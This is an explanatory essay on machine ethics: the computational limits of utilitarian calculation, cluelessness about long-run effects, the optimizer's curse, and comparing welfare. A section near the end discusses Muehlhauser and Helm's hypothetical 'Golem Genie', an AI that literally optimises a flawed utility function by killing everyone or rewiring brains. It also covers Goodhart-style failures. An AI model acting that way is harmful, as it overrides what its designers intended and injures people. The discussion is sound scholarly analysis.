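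NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and they are probably harder than any problem in NP. A problem is undecidable if no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

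### Comparing ethical theories

If the utilitarian calculation takes too long, another moral theory may be easier to apply. In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) defined a condition that an act must satisfy under hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, and analysed how long each condition takes to meet. Hedonism was the least complex, and consequentialism and deontology were in equivalent complexity classes. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, by Stenseke and Balkenius, reports that Reynolds found both need exponential time in the worst case.

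They contrast this with a later study by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, which found that checking a plan against certain deontological principles took time proportional to the size of the problem, whereas checking it against the utilitarian principle was PSPACE-complete.

The two results can both be right, because a moral theory's complexity depends on how it is turned into a precise problem. If deontology is a list of forbidden acts, a machine can check a 30-step plan with 30 look-ups, whereas a utilitarian machine also has to establish that no other plan is better. But a duty to avoid causing harm requires predictions too, and Lindner and colleagues found that such principles are also intractable in the worst case, on the usual assumptions. The look-ups are also quick only if the machine can already recognise a lie or a betrayal.

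None of this is evidence about which moral theory is true. A utilitarian can accept that the right act is often impossible to identify, as Hare did when he advised people to rely mostly on trained feelings. Reynolds also argued that computers need not be ethical in the same way as humans, and the claim that machines could calculate instead of relying on emotions depends on this.

### Which parts of the calculation are hard

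The utilitarian calculation combines several problems, and some are much harder than others.

| Problem | What the result takes as known | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of n single acts | The value of each act's outcome | Tractable, with n look-ups |
| Choosing the best one or two acts | The value of every single act and pair | Tractable, with about n² look-ups |
| Choosing the best combination of any size | The value of every combination | Intractable, with 2ⁿ − 1 combinations or more |
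| Finding the exact probability of an outcome | The network of causes and their probabilities | NP-hard in general, tractable for simple chains |
| Planning a fixed number of steps with incomplete information | The possible states, their values and all the probabilities | PSPACE-complete |
| Planning an unlimited number of steps with incomplete information | The same | Undecidable |

The number of possible plans grows faster if the order of the acts matters. Four acts make 15 combinations but 64 ordered plans, and ten make 1,023 combinations but 9,864,100 ordered plans.

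The fourth row concerns probabilities such as the 0.3 chance that Tom finds out who talked. To work this out, Mara would have to consider who else knows the secret, whom his sister might tell, and what Tom would infer from her behaviour. A Bayesian network represents these factors as points joined by arrows, with probabilities attached. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard.

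The difficulty of the calculation depends on how people are connected as well as how many there are. If gossip passes along a single chain of 30 people, each of whom either hears it or does not, the calculation takes roughly 30 × 2² = 120 steps. It may take far more if everyone in a village talks to everyone else.

The last two rows describe Mara's situation more realistically, since she acts repeatedly and can't see what other people are thinking. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the result for a fixed number of steps in 1987, and Madani and colleagues published the one for an unlimited number of steps in 2003. Both results concern finding the best possible plan.

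All the results in the table assume that someone has already supplied the values and probabilities, which is a separate difficulty.

### Saving an answer as a rule

A machine that encounters the same situation again does not have to repeat the whole calculation. Stenseke and Balkenius tested this in a simulated world with ten situations. Each situation offered several acts, each with a fixed value set at random between −40 and +40. The programs started without these values and could learn them only by performing the acts. Each program made 300 decisions, and the researchers counted every operation as one unit of time.

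One program tried every act in a situation, then compared all their values each time the situation came up again. Another repeated the first act it found with a positive value. A third also tried every act, but then saved the best one as a rule for that situation and followed the rule without comparing anything.

All three programs began to settle after about 100 decisions. The program that accepted any positive value was much faster than the one that compared everything, but its choices were only acceptable. The program that saved rules reached the best available choices with one-twentieth of the computing needed to compare everything. Stenseke and Balkenius see this program as a form of rule consequentialism, in which rules save the work of calculating consequences.

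The saving in computing depends on situations repeating. With 300 decisions and ten situations, each situation came up 30 times on average. If every situation had been new, the program would have stored rules that it never used. The values also stayed the same, so no rule went out of date. A rule of always keeping Tom's secrets, by contrast, might go out of date when he moves abroad.

Exploring was also harmless in the simulation, since an act worth −40 hurt nobody, whereas Mara would have to betray Tom to find out how much it hurt him. Stenseke and Balkenius accept that this kind of exploration suits only situations where no act is devastating.

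### More people or a longer view

When a machine cannot follow every consequence for everyone, it has to leave something out. Kanwal and colleagues model the choice with a network whose points are the people or groups that matter, and whose lines show who directly affects whom. They define breadth, b, as the number of points plus the number of lines. The horizon, H, is the number of steps for which the machine follows consequences. Their simplified formula for the cost is

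cost = αb + βbHᵖ

The first term is the cost of representing the network, and the second is the cost of following it for H steps. The constants α, β and p depend on the machine and the problem, and p is at least 1. A machine with a computing budget of B can afford a horizon of at most

H = (B/(βb) − α/β)^(1/p)

Suppose that α, β and p are all 1 and the budget is 2,100. A group of 13 people who all affect one another has 13 points and 78 lines, so b is 91 and the machine can look 22 steps ahead. With 24 people, b is 300 and the machine can look 6 steps ahead. With 36 people, b is 666 and it can look only 2 steps ahead.

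The formula understates how much computing a machine would need, because it omits the search through possible sequences, which took 32,000 years in the first example. Kanwal and colleagues acknowledge that this search can grow exponentially, but they exclude it to isolate the trade-off between breadth and horizon.

They illustrate the trade-off with a small online community of two extremists, two moderates, and a "connector" who links the two sides. Polarisation starts at 1 for the extremists, 0.6 for the connector and 0 for the moderates. A moderator can sanction any of them once, at the start. A sanction immediately cuts the user's polarisation to 0.2 and their influence to a tenth. It also causes resentment, which adds to the user's polarisation at every later step and fades by 5% each time.

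Welfare is always zero or negative in this model. It falls as users become more polarised and as linked users disagree more. Each step counts for 10% less than the one before. The totals for the three main options are as follows.

| Steps counted | No sanctions | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
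| Unlimited | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Over two steps, it looks better to sanction the connector too, because this stops polarisation from spreading to the moderates. But the connector is linked to everyone, so the connector's resentment gradually affects the whole community. With the published numbers, not sanctioning the connector becomes the better choice once the seventh step is counted. A moderator who looked only two steps ahead would have a regret of about 0.32 over an unlimited horizon.

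Too little breadth can cause the same regret. If the moderator's model treats the extremists and the connector as one group, the moderator has to sanction all of them or none, and a longer horizon won't help. Grouping the two extremists together and the two moderates together is harmless, as long as the connector remains separate. So a machine can sometimes simplify its model a great deal without loss, but only if it still separates people it may need to treat differently.

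The short-sighted choice is still much better than doing nothing. It raises the unlimited total from −1.348 to −0.955, which is about 55% of the improvement the best choice would bring.

Kanwal and colleagues assume that the moderator knows exactly how welfare depends on polarisation and how resentment spreads, and calculates without mistakes. The result depends on these assumptions. If sanctions caused no resentment, for example, sanctioning the connector as well would have been right all along. Their example proves that a short horizon can reverse a verdict, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the numbers are invented.

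The discount of 10% per step is also hard to reconcile with act utilitarianism, which counts a person's suffering at step 44 as much as a person's suffering today. The discount keeps the total finite over an unlimited future, and it makes a fixed horizon safer because welfare 44 steps ahead counts for only about 1% as much as welfare now. Without the discount, there is no general limit on how much a machine could lose by stopping early.

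### The halting problem

Some critics think moral machines face a more basic obstacle than the amount of computing required. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, argues that machines that learn their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents, because nobody can guarantee that they will always reach a decision. The argument relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

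Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can solve every case of the halting problem, which is to predict whether a given program will eventually stop. If a checker could always predict this correctly, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. The prediction would then be false, so the checker cannot exist.

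Passamonti imagines a military drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft. It has learned to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. After approving the strike, it detects civilians next to the target. It has to reconsider, but unlike a human operator, who would always decide, it might go on calculating forever and meanwhile carry out the strike by default. A "Moral Checking Machine" that predicted whether the drone would reach a decision would solve the halting problem, so Passamonti concludes that nobody can build one.

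But Turing's proof rules out only a checker that works for all programs. People can easily tell that some programs stop. For example, a program that considers ten options at each of six steps compares at most a million sequences and then stops, provided that each evaluation also stops. The argument therefore doesn't apply to calculations like this one, which look a fixed number of steps ahead.

Learning the principles from data does not change this, because an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations on each input. It will therefore reach a decision, though possibly a terrible one. Passamonti stresses that people cannot inspect what a machine has learned from data and so cannot predict whether it will decide, but the number of operations is fixed even if nobody understands the numbers the network has learned.

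Designers can also add a time limit and a default action. Passamonti's drone kills the civilians because the strike goes ahead unless the drone decides otherwise. If the drone aborted whenever time ran out, the civilians would survive even if the calculation never finished. Aborting is not always safer, so someone would have to choose the default in advance. People also sometimes freeze or run out of time, and Passamonti does not show that a human operator would always reach a decision. If moral agency requires a guarantee of reaching one, people may not qualify either.

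Something like Passamonti's worry does apply to planning without a fixed horizon, since no program can always find the best such plan when information is incomplete. Fixing the horizon removes that problem but adds regret from ignoring later consequences. Even then, the machine can be too slow. The one with 10³⁰ sequences is certain to stop, but only after 32,000 years, and at least one experimental robot has hesitated between two rescues until it was too late for either.

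### Approximate answers

If NP-hard problems have no fast solutions, no machine can do the exact calculation for every large moral problem, so its answers would often be approximations, as people's feelings are. But step 4 of the argument requires only that the machine's answers be closer to the right answer than people's feelings are, and the difficulty of exact calculation does not rule that out.

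Approximating can take little computing. If a machine picks 459 of the 10³⁰ sequences at random and evaluates them correctly, there is a 99% chance that at least one is in the best 1%, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is about 0.01. The number would be the same if there were 10⁶⁰ sequences. But the best 1% contains 10²⁸ sequences, and a few of them may be far better than the rest. If only one sequence in a billion saves a life, a small random sample will almost certainly miss them all.

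Programs that play Go do much better than random sampling. They beat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves, by combining a partial search with learned estimates of how promising a position is. But a Go program can play millions of games and find out who won each one, and there is no comparable way to find out which of millions of moral decisions were right.

Some proofs do apply to approximations. One problem is how to divide attention among several things that change even while nobody attends to them. A social worker with more families than she can visit faces this problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that even determining whether the best plan achieves anything is intractable. So, on the usual assumptions, no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of the best result.

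That still concerns guarantees for every possible case, which feelings don't offer. To guide Mara better than her guilt does, a machine needs a lower average regret over the dilemmas she actually meets. Worst-case proofs don't determine that average, so they can neither support nor refute step 4. Someone would have to measure how well the machine does on those dilemmas.

The proofs also limit the proxy claim. If brains have the same computational limits as other physical systems, as many researchers assume, feelings cannot match the exact sum in every case either. At best, they match it in common cases or in cases with a simple structure.

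### Learned shortcuts in machines

Many decisions have to be made quickly. Suppose a self-driving car can evaluate 10¹² sequences a second, with ten options at each step, and has a tenth of a second to choose. It can search 11 steps ahead. If each step covers a tenth of a second of driving, the search reaches just over a second into the future. The car needs a quicker method to account for anything later, or anything too complicated to simulate.

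One kind of shortcut removes options before the search begins, as Damasio's somatic markers are supposed to do for people. If a learned signal ruled out six of the machine's ten options at each of the 30 steps, 4³⁰ sequences would remain, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. Checking them would take just over a second instead of 32,000 years. But the signal might also remove the best option. If it had a 1% chance of doing so at each step, independently of the others, the best sequence would have a 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, chance of surviving all 30 steps.

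Kanwal and colleagues interpret moral rules in a similar way, as limits on which acts an agent considers at all. They interpret virtue ethics as a learned response with a horizon of zero, meaning that the agent has learned from experience how to act and does so without looking ahead. They admit that these are caricatures of the theories, but their version of virtue ethics is a good description of the program that saved its best act as a rule.

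A different kind of shortcut is to add an estimate of what lies beyond the horizon. In the content-moderation example, a moderator who looks two steps ahead prefers, by 0.209, to sanction the connector too. Suppose the moderator had learned from experience to subtract 0.25 whenever a sanction falls on someone with many links. Looking two steps ahead, the moderator would then prefer to sanction only the extremists, which is the right answer when the horizon is unlimited.

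This penalty would do for the machine roughly what guilt does for Mara. It would count against a certain kind of act immediately, without any prediction of the consequences. Like guilt, it would also fail in a community where sanctions cause no resentment, because it would still apply and lead to the worse choice.

A machine might not need many examples to learn such a shortcut. Leslie Valiant's theory of learning, from 1984, includes a formula for the number that suffices:

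n = (1/ε) × ln(N/δ)

Here N is the number of candidate rules, ε is the highest error rate tolerated, and δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with a rule that exceeds it. With a billion candidates, an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, about 507 examples are enough. With a trillion candidates, the number rises only to about 645.

The formula assumes that one of the candidate rules is perfect, that the machine finds a rule that fits every example, and that the examples are a random sample of the cases it will handle later. Finding a rule that fits can be intractable. The examples also need correct labels, which are hard to get for moral verdicts. An error rate of 5% may be unacceptable if the errors include the most serious cases.

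After making a decision, a machine could rerun the case overnight with a longer horizon, compare the new result with the shortcut's result, and adjust the shortcut. It could do this for thousands of real and hypothetical cases, while a person like Mara can think over only a few of her choices.

A machine that can either calculate or use a shortcut needs a way to choose between them. Kanwal and colleagues include this in their model as an "allocation rule", which sets the breadth and the horizon for each situation. Working out the best allocation every time would add another long calculation before the first could start, so in practice the machine would have to rely on quick signs that a case is unusual or that a lot is at stake. Simon thought that emotions interrupt people for much the same reason. A machine that failed to detect such signs would keep using its usual shortcut.

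## Decision theory: unknown consequences, estimation error and unspecified values

A machine with unlimited computing power could follow every possible sequence of acts to its end. It would still need probabilities and values, such as the chance that Tom finds out who talked and a figure for the trust he would lose. Computing alone does not supply these, and in some cases there may be no correct figure.

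### Effects that nobody can foresee

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people know almost nothing about which acts have the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out his reasoning. Many important acts, such as killing someone, affect who will exist in later generations, and many trivial acts lead indirectly to acts of this kind. The effects spread through later history in ways nobody can trace, so the foreseeable consequences are only "a drop in the ocean". Philosophers use the term cluelessness for this lack of an adequate basis for estimating the long-run consequences that may decide which act is best.

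*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. Helping her slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys home, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who lives a different life and has different descendants. Effects like these grow over time, whereas the philosopher J. J. C. Smart had compared remote consequences to ripples that fade as they cross a pond.

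The good and bad effects do not cancel out either. Suppose that telling Tom's sister is worth +4, as in Mara's safer cases, and also leads to 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit. If these effects are independent, their total will typically be about 80 units above or below zero. In about 48% of cases, they will make Mara's good deed harmful overall. Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

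But expected utility depends on probabilities, not on how things turn out. Each later effect is as likely to be good as bad, so it contributes nothing to the expected total, which is still +4. Greaves argues that most unforeseeable effects are like this. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but failing to help her could just as plausibly lead to one.

This reply relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when the evidence does not favour any of them. Lenman rejects the principle because it can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and we know only that each book has a single colour. The principle seems to give a probability of 1/2 that the book is red, since it is either red or not, but if we list ten possible colours, the probability seems to be 1/10. Greaves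 replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Medical researchers often start from a similar assumption when they calculate how likely a treatment is to work, and few people would ignore their doctor's advice because of this. Nobody has worked out exactly when the principle applies, but the symmetry between helping and not helping is much clearer than the symmetry between colours.

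### When the reasons do not balance

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's "simple" cluelessness. In "complex" cluelessness, we have specific reasons to think one act will have better long-run effects, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators recommend it because it saves the lives of young children at low cost. But those children may grow up to have children of their own, and lower child mortality also affects how many children other families have. There are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The political scientist Emily Clough has also warned that governments may provide less healthcare when foreign donors pay for it. These arguments are not symmetrical, so the principle of indifference does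 not apply.

Suppose a donation does 5 units of direct good, and its effect on population brings either 50 units of benefit or 50 of harm. If the probability of harm is 0.4, the donation's expected value is 5 + 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = +15. If the probability is 0.6, the expected value is −5, and keeping the money would be better.

One response is to settle on a probability anyway and pick the option with the best expected total. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) notes that the philosopher Andreas Mogensen calls this naive. Greaves allows that it may be correct but explores an alternative, in which a rational person keeps a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Whether the donor may donate then depends on the decision rule. A lenient rule permits any act unless some other act beats it on every probability in the set, so it permits both donating and not donating.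 A strict rule forbids an act if another beats it on at least one probability in the set, so it forbids both. Greaves tentatively prefers a third rule, under which there is no definite fact about whether either act is permissible.

If she is right, unlimited computing would not help in such cases. A machine could calculate +15 and −5 perfectly, but there would be no single expected utility for it to approximate. The proxy claim would have the same problem, since sympathy would have no single value to approximate either. More evidence might help, because researchers can study how child mortality affects birth rates, and a machine could combine more studies than any person could read. But nobody has thought of some other consequences, so nobody has estimated their probability.

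*Cluelessness* applies this worry only to complex cases, but *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is more serious than Greaves believes. The two kinds of case are hard to tell apart. If Mara reveals Tom's plan, his sister may become warier of business partners for the rest of her life, which could systematically help or harm everyone she might have worked with.

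A forum post, *consequentialism and cluelessness*, defends consequentialism by separating what matters from what people can find out, arguing that distant consequences matter even if nobody can predict them. This defends step 1 of the argument well, but not step 4, because a machine needs more than a true theory to identify the right act. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, notes that unpredictable consequences may also threaten ethical theories other than utilitarianism, and Greaves points out that any plausible theory gives consequences some weight.

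### Whether feelings cope better

Mara's guilt does not change when she learns that her decision may affect who is alive in 500 years. In simple cases this does no harm, because the distant effects add nothing to the expected total, and a machine could ignore them too. In complex cases, ignoring them may be a mistake. Someone who feels sorry for a child with malaria may be certain that she should donate, but only because arguments about population do not affect her sympathy, so her certainty is not evidence against those arguments.

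Burch-Brown (2014) is more optimistic. In *Clues for Consequentialists*, she uses statistical reasoning to argue that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have good reason to follow strategies based on them. Guilt might help Mara follow such a strategy, such as keeping promises, even though she cannot foresee the consequences of any particular promise. But people can observe these patterns only over periods they have records for. Mara's feelings come from her own experience and that of people around her, which covers a few decades at most.

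Greaves also discusses an unease that seems to be about cluelessness itself. Many people give less to charity than they otherwise would because they are uneasy about whether their money does any good. Yet most people are not especially troubled when they choose a career or decide whether to have children, although the reasons on each side of those decisions similarly fail to balance out. Greaves concludes that the unease about charity either is excessive or has some other source. In both cases, how uneasy people feel is a poor measure of how clueless they are.

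### The optimizer's curse

Where probabilities and values do exist, a machine's estimates of them will contain errors. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that choosing the option with the highest estimate introduces a bias even if every estimate is unbiased, so even small errors may not average out.

Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a random error that follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a machine that picks the option with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by that much on average. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its error was positive, so picking the highest estimate favours options that were overestimated. With 30 options, the highest estimate is about 2 units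 too high on average, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. A machine that considers more options will therefore overestimate its choice by more, unless it corrects for this.

The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. The following figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which fixed an error in their original simulation. The figures are again for three options and a standard error of 1.

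| Gap between one option's true value and the next | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

When the gap is 0, the overestimate is largest but the regret is zero, because every option is equally good. So the curse can make a machine greatly overestimate how much good it will do without making it choose badly. The overestimate matters if the machine has to decide whether an act's benefits outweigh a definite drawback, such as breaking a promise.

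The curse does more damage when some estimates are less accurate than others. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes, each labelled with an estimate of how many gold coins it contains. One label reads 50 and is almost exact. The other nine could be wrong by about 20 coins in either direction, and the highest of them reads 60. Those nine boxes each contain 45 coins, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets about five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, a post about charities, titotal likewise warns that ranking by estimated impact favours the projects whose impact is most uncertain.

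### Correcting an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a distribution of how valuable such options usually are. If both the true values and the errors follow normal curves, the formula is

corrected value = prior mean + α × (estimate − prior mean)

α = 1 / (1 + (s/t)²)

Here s is the standard error of the estimate and t is the standard deviation of the true values. α is close to 1 for an accurate estimate, which hardly changes, and close to 0 for an inaccurate one, which moves most of the way to the prior mean.

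In the earlier figures, telling is worth −2 in eight of Mara's ten dilemmas and +4 in the other two. The mean is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 2.4. Suppose a machine estimates that telling is worth +4 this time. If its standard error is also 2.4, then α is 0.5 and the corrected value is −0.8 + 0.5 × 4.8 = +1.6, so Mara should tell. If its standard error is 7.2, then α is 0.1 and the corrected value is −0.8 + 0.1 × 4.8 = −0.32, so she should stay silent. The values of telling are not normally distributed, but an exact calculation with normally distributed errors leads to the same two choices.

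This gives guilt a role that the original argument did not mention. On Cushman's theory, guilt could reflect a stored value for telling, learned from many earlier confidences. In this example that value is the prior mean, −0.8. Someone with a rough calculation and a well-trained feeling should combine them, giving more weight to whichever is more accurate. A machine could do this without feeling guilt, by using a record of past cases. But if the only record is what experienced people feel about breaking confidences, a machine that ignored their feelings would make worse decisions.

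The correction can fail if the prior is wrong. If the machine wrongly assumed a mean of +2, its inaccurate estimate would become 2 + 0.1 × 2 = +2.2, and it would recommend telling. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the right prior is not obvious, and charity evaluators face the same difficulty. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell does not explicitly correct for the curse, though it multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence may not replicate.

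### When simple rules predict better

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the optimizer's curse to overfitting, in which a model matches the data it was built from but predicts new cases badly. Overfitting is central to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's defence of heuristics. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue that using less information can make predictions more accurate. This challenges the common assumption that heuristics save effort but lose some accuracy, which Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) call the accuracy–effort trade-off in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*. If they are right, a feeling that ignores most of a situation might do better than a detailed calculation, even when the calculation takes no effort.

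The reason is that predictions can go wrong in two ways. Bias is the error that would remain on average if one could repeat the whole procedure with many different samples of data. Variance measures how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Apart from noise that nobody could predict, the expected squared error is

bias² + variance

A rule that ignores most information may have a large bias, but it changes little from sample to sample. A flexible model has less bias but more variance. *Gigerenzer and Brighton* (2012), a blog post about their paper, explains that this is because the model responds to random noise as well as to real patterns.

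Suppose a betrayal reduces the average friend's trust by 20 units, with a standard deviation of 4 across friends. If Mara assumes 20 for everyone, her average squared error is 4² = 16, all from bias. She could instead estimate each friend's figure from his past reactions. If each observation has a random error with a standard deviation of 10, using the mean of n observations gives an average squared error of 100/n, all from variance. She could also combine the two estimates with Smith and Winkler's formula.

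| Observations of the friend | Error if Mara assumes 20 | Error if she uses only his past reactions | Error if she combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 50 | 12.1 |
| 7 | 16 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| 25 | 16 | 4 | 3.2 |

With two observations, the simple rule is much better than the personal estimate, even though it ignores everything about the friend. The rule stops being better at seven observations. It would also do badly if friends varied more. With a standard deviation of 12 instead of 4, its error would be 144, and a personal estimate from two observations would be better.

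Gigerenzer's case is therefore strongest when data are scarce and the rule suits the environment. *Homo Heuristicus* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2012) accordingly treats the conditions under which a heuristic succeeds or fails as a research question. Simple rules lose their advantage when data are plentiful, and they can fail suddenly when circumstances change.

In the last column, combining the rule with the observations is better than using either alone, however many observations there are. A machine can combine them too, so the case for simple rules counts against a machine that fits a complicated model to a handful of examples, but not against machines in general. It supports feelings only if they have come to follow the right rule.

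### Comparing people's welfare

To work out which act produces the most welfare, someone has to compare Tom's loss with his sister's gain, even if they can predict perfectly what will happen to both. If we infer people's utilities from their choices, the numbers have no fixed unit. A benefit of 12 to the sister on one scale is 24 on another that describes her choices equally well, just as the same temperature has different values in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose Tom's total loss from the quarrel and the loss of trust is 14. Telling then scores 12 − 14 = −2 on the first scale and 24 − 14 = +10 on the second. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) lists this problem among the obstacles to building a machine that maximises value.

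A designer could give everybody a scale from 0 for their worst outcome to 100 for their best. If the choice is only about lunch, the scale gives a slight preference for soup as much weight as a severe nut allergy. Extending the scale to whole lives avoids this, but it assumes that everyone's best possible life is equally good, which may be false of people whose depression never lifts.

In practice, people make these comparisons partly through empathy. Mara can imagine being in Tom's position and then in his sister's, and notice which seems worse. Her answer will be biased if she prefers Tom, but without empathy or some other evidence of how strongly each of them feels, she would have no basis for choosing one scale over the other. A machine could use tears, heart rates or what people say, but it would need to allow for people who conceal or exaggerate their distress.

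The problem is harder for other species. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering proposes that moral standing is a matter of degree and that humans have stronger preferences than mice, which have stronger preferences than bacteria. It argues that treating moral standing this way avoids a sudden jump between two nearly identical creatures. But a designer would still have to decide how many mice count as much as one person, which a continuous scale does not specify.

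### Uncertainty about moral theories

A designer may also be unsure whether utilitarianism is true. One way to handle this is to treat moral theories like possible states of the world, and weight an action's score under each theory by the probability that the theory is correct. Suppose Mara assigns a probability of 0.7 to utilitarianism and 0.3 to a theory on which breaking a confidence is seriously wrong. In a safer case, telling scores +4 under utilitarianism. If it scores −5 under the other theory, the average is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 5 = +1.3, but if it scores −15, the average is −1.7.

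Neither theory includes a way to convert its units into the other's, so comparing them is much like comparing Tom with his sister. Another problem arises if one theory forbids betrayal absolutely and the machine treats this as an infinite penalty. Even a 1% probability that the theory is true will then outweigh any finite benefit. A machine could avoid the averaging by following only the most probable theory, but it would then ignore even a 49% chance of doing something terrible.

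Guilt might contribute to Mara's answer here too. The strength of her reluctance may reflect how serious she thinks the betrayal would be if the second theory is true. But people are often reluctant for other reasons, such as fear of being found out, and a designer who measured wrongness by the strength of a feeling would have to separate those reasons from guilt.

### A powerful machine with a slightly wrong function

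Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a small mistake in the utility function could be disastrous if the machine is powerful enough. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce any consistent set of moral principles throughout the universe, exactly as stated. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each having the same intensely pleasant experience forever. It could minimise human suffering by painlessly killing everyone.

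People's desires are often inconsistent or conflict with other people's, so even the seemingly safer instruction to satisfy them could go wrong. Muehlhauser and Helm think the genie's most efficient solution might be to alter people's brains so that they want only to lie on the ground. In each case, the genie carries out its instructions correctly, but the people who wrote them expected it to use ordinary methods and did not think to write down everything else they cared about.

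*Reducing Suffering* answers that a machine built to satisfy preferences would not do something nobody wants, since not wanting one's brain altered is itself a preference. This reply works if the machine counts the preferences people have now, but not if it counts only those they will have after the alteration. Counting only present preferences, however, ignores that people change their minds and that future people will have preferences of their own. The instruction to satisfy preferences does not specify which ones count, so a designer has to choose.

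Statistics gives a reason to expect trouble from strong optimisation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists at least four ways in which choosing by an imperfect measure can fail, and two are relevant here. One is the optimizer's curse, in which the option that scores highest is likely to be one whose score overstates its value, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. The other is searching beyond the range in which the measure was reliable. Pleasure usually accompanies friendship and success, so in ordinary life it is a fair measure of how well someone is doing. It stops being a fair measure when a machine can stimulate pleasure directly, without friendship or success.

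But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports a proof that stronger optimisation does not make things worse if the errors are independent of true value and extreme errors are rare enough. The paper also describes a case where the errors depend on true value. True values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the measure is exact except for options with true values between −1 and 1, whose scores have large random errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 2, options that score at least 2 have an average true value of about 0.57. Options that score at least 4 average only about 0.32, because nearly all of them are mediocre options with large favourable errors.

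Muehlhauser and Helm's conclusion depends on what kind of mistake the designer makes. A machine that overvalued everyone's trust by 10% would probably keep a few too many secrets, but one that left out autonomy altogether might make extreme choices that no ordinary person would consider. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) suggests that it is sometimes safer to optimise only up to a point. For example, a machine might accept an option in the top 5% instead of searching for the highest score.

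The argument also concerns machines that act on their own. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser only makes recommendations, and a user told to fill the universe with tiny minds would refuse, probably because the idea disturbs her. Muehlhauser and Helm use the same kind of reaction as evidence when they infer from people's dislike of imagined worlds full of pleasure that people also value other things. A committed hedonist could reply that these reactions are biased and that the genie's universe is the best one. But someone who dismisses every such reaction has few other ways to discover that a utility function omits something.

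### Whether a utility function needs terms for affect

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, claim that a machine may violate people's moral intuitions if its utility function has no terms for affect (feelings of pleasantness or unpleasantness, and of arousal). They start from a principle in cybernetics, the study of control systems, that whatever regulates a system well must contain a model of it. To respect people's moral intuitions, a machine therefore needs a model of those intuitions. According to neuroscientific work they cite, affect is part of every moral judgment, so they conclude that the model should include it.

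They also object to the form of the classical utilitarian function, which they write as U(s′), where s′ is the outcome. People care about who did something and how, as well as about the result. Aliman and Kester therefore propose

Uₓ(s, a, s′)

This is the value that a person x gives to moving from situation s to situation s′ by act a. It depends on x's bodily signals, perceptions and memories. Because people's views change, the proposal is to update the function regularly, much as a democracy holds regular elections.

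The new form is closer to utilitarianism than it looks, because a utilitarian can include how an outcome came about in the description of that outcome. "The sister knows because Mara broke her word" and "the sister knows because she overheard Tom" are then different outcomes. But Aliman and Kester are right that a function that left out this history would give both the same value.

Their argument about affect conflates the feelings of the people an act affects with the feelings of the person judging it. Tom's hurt belongs in any utilitarian calculation, so a utility function does need information about affect in that sense.

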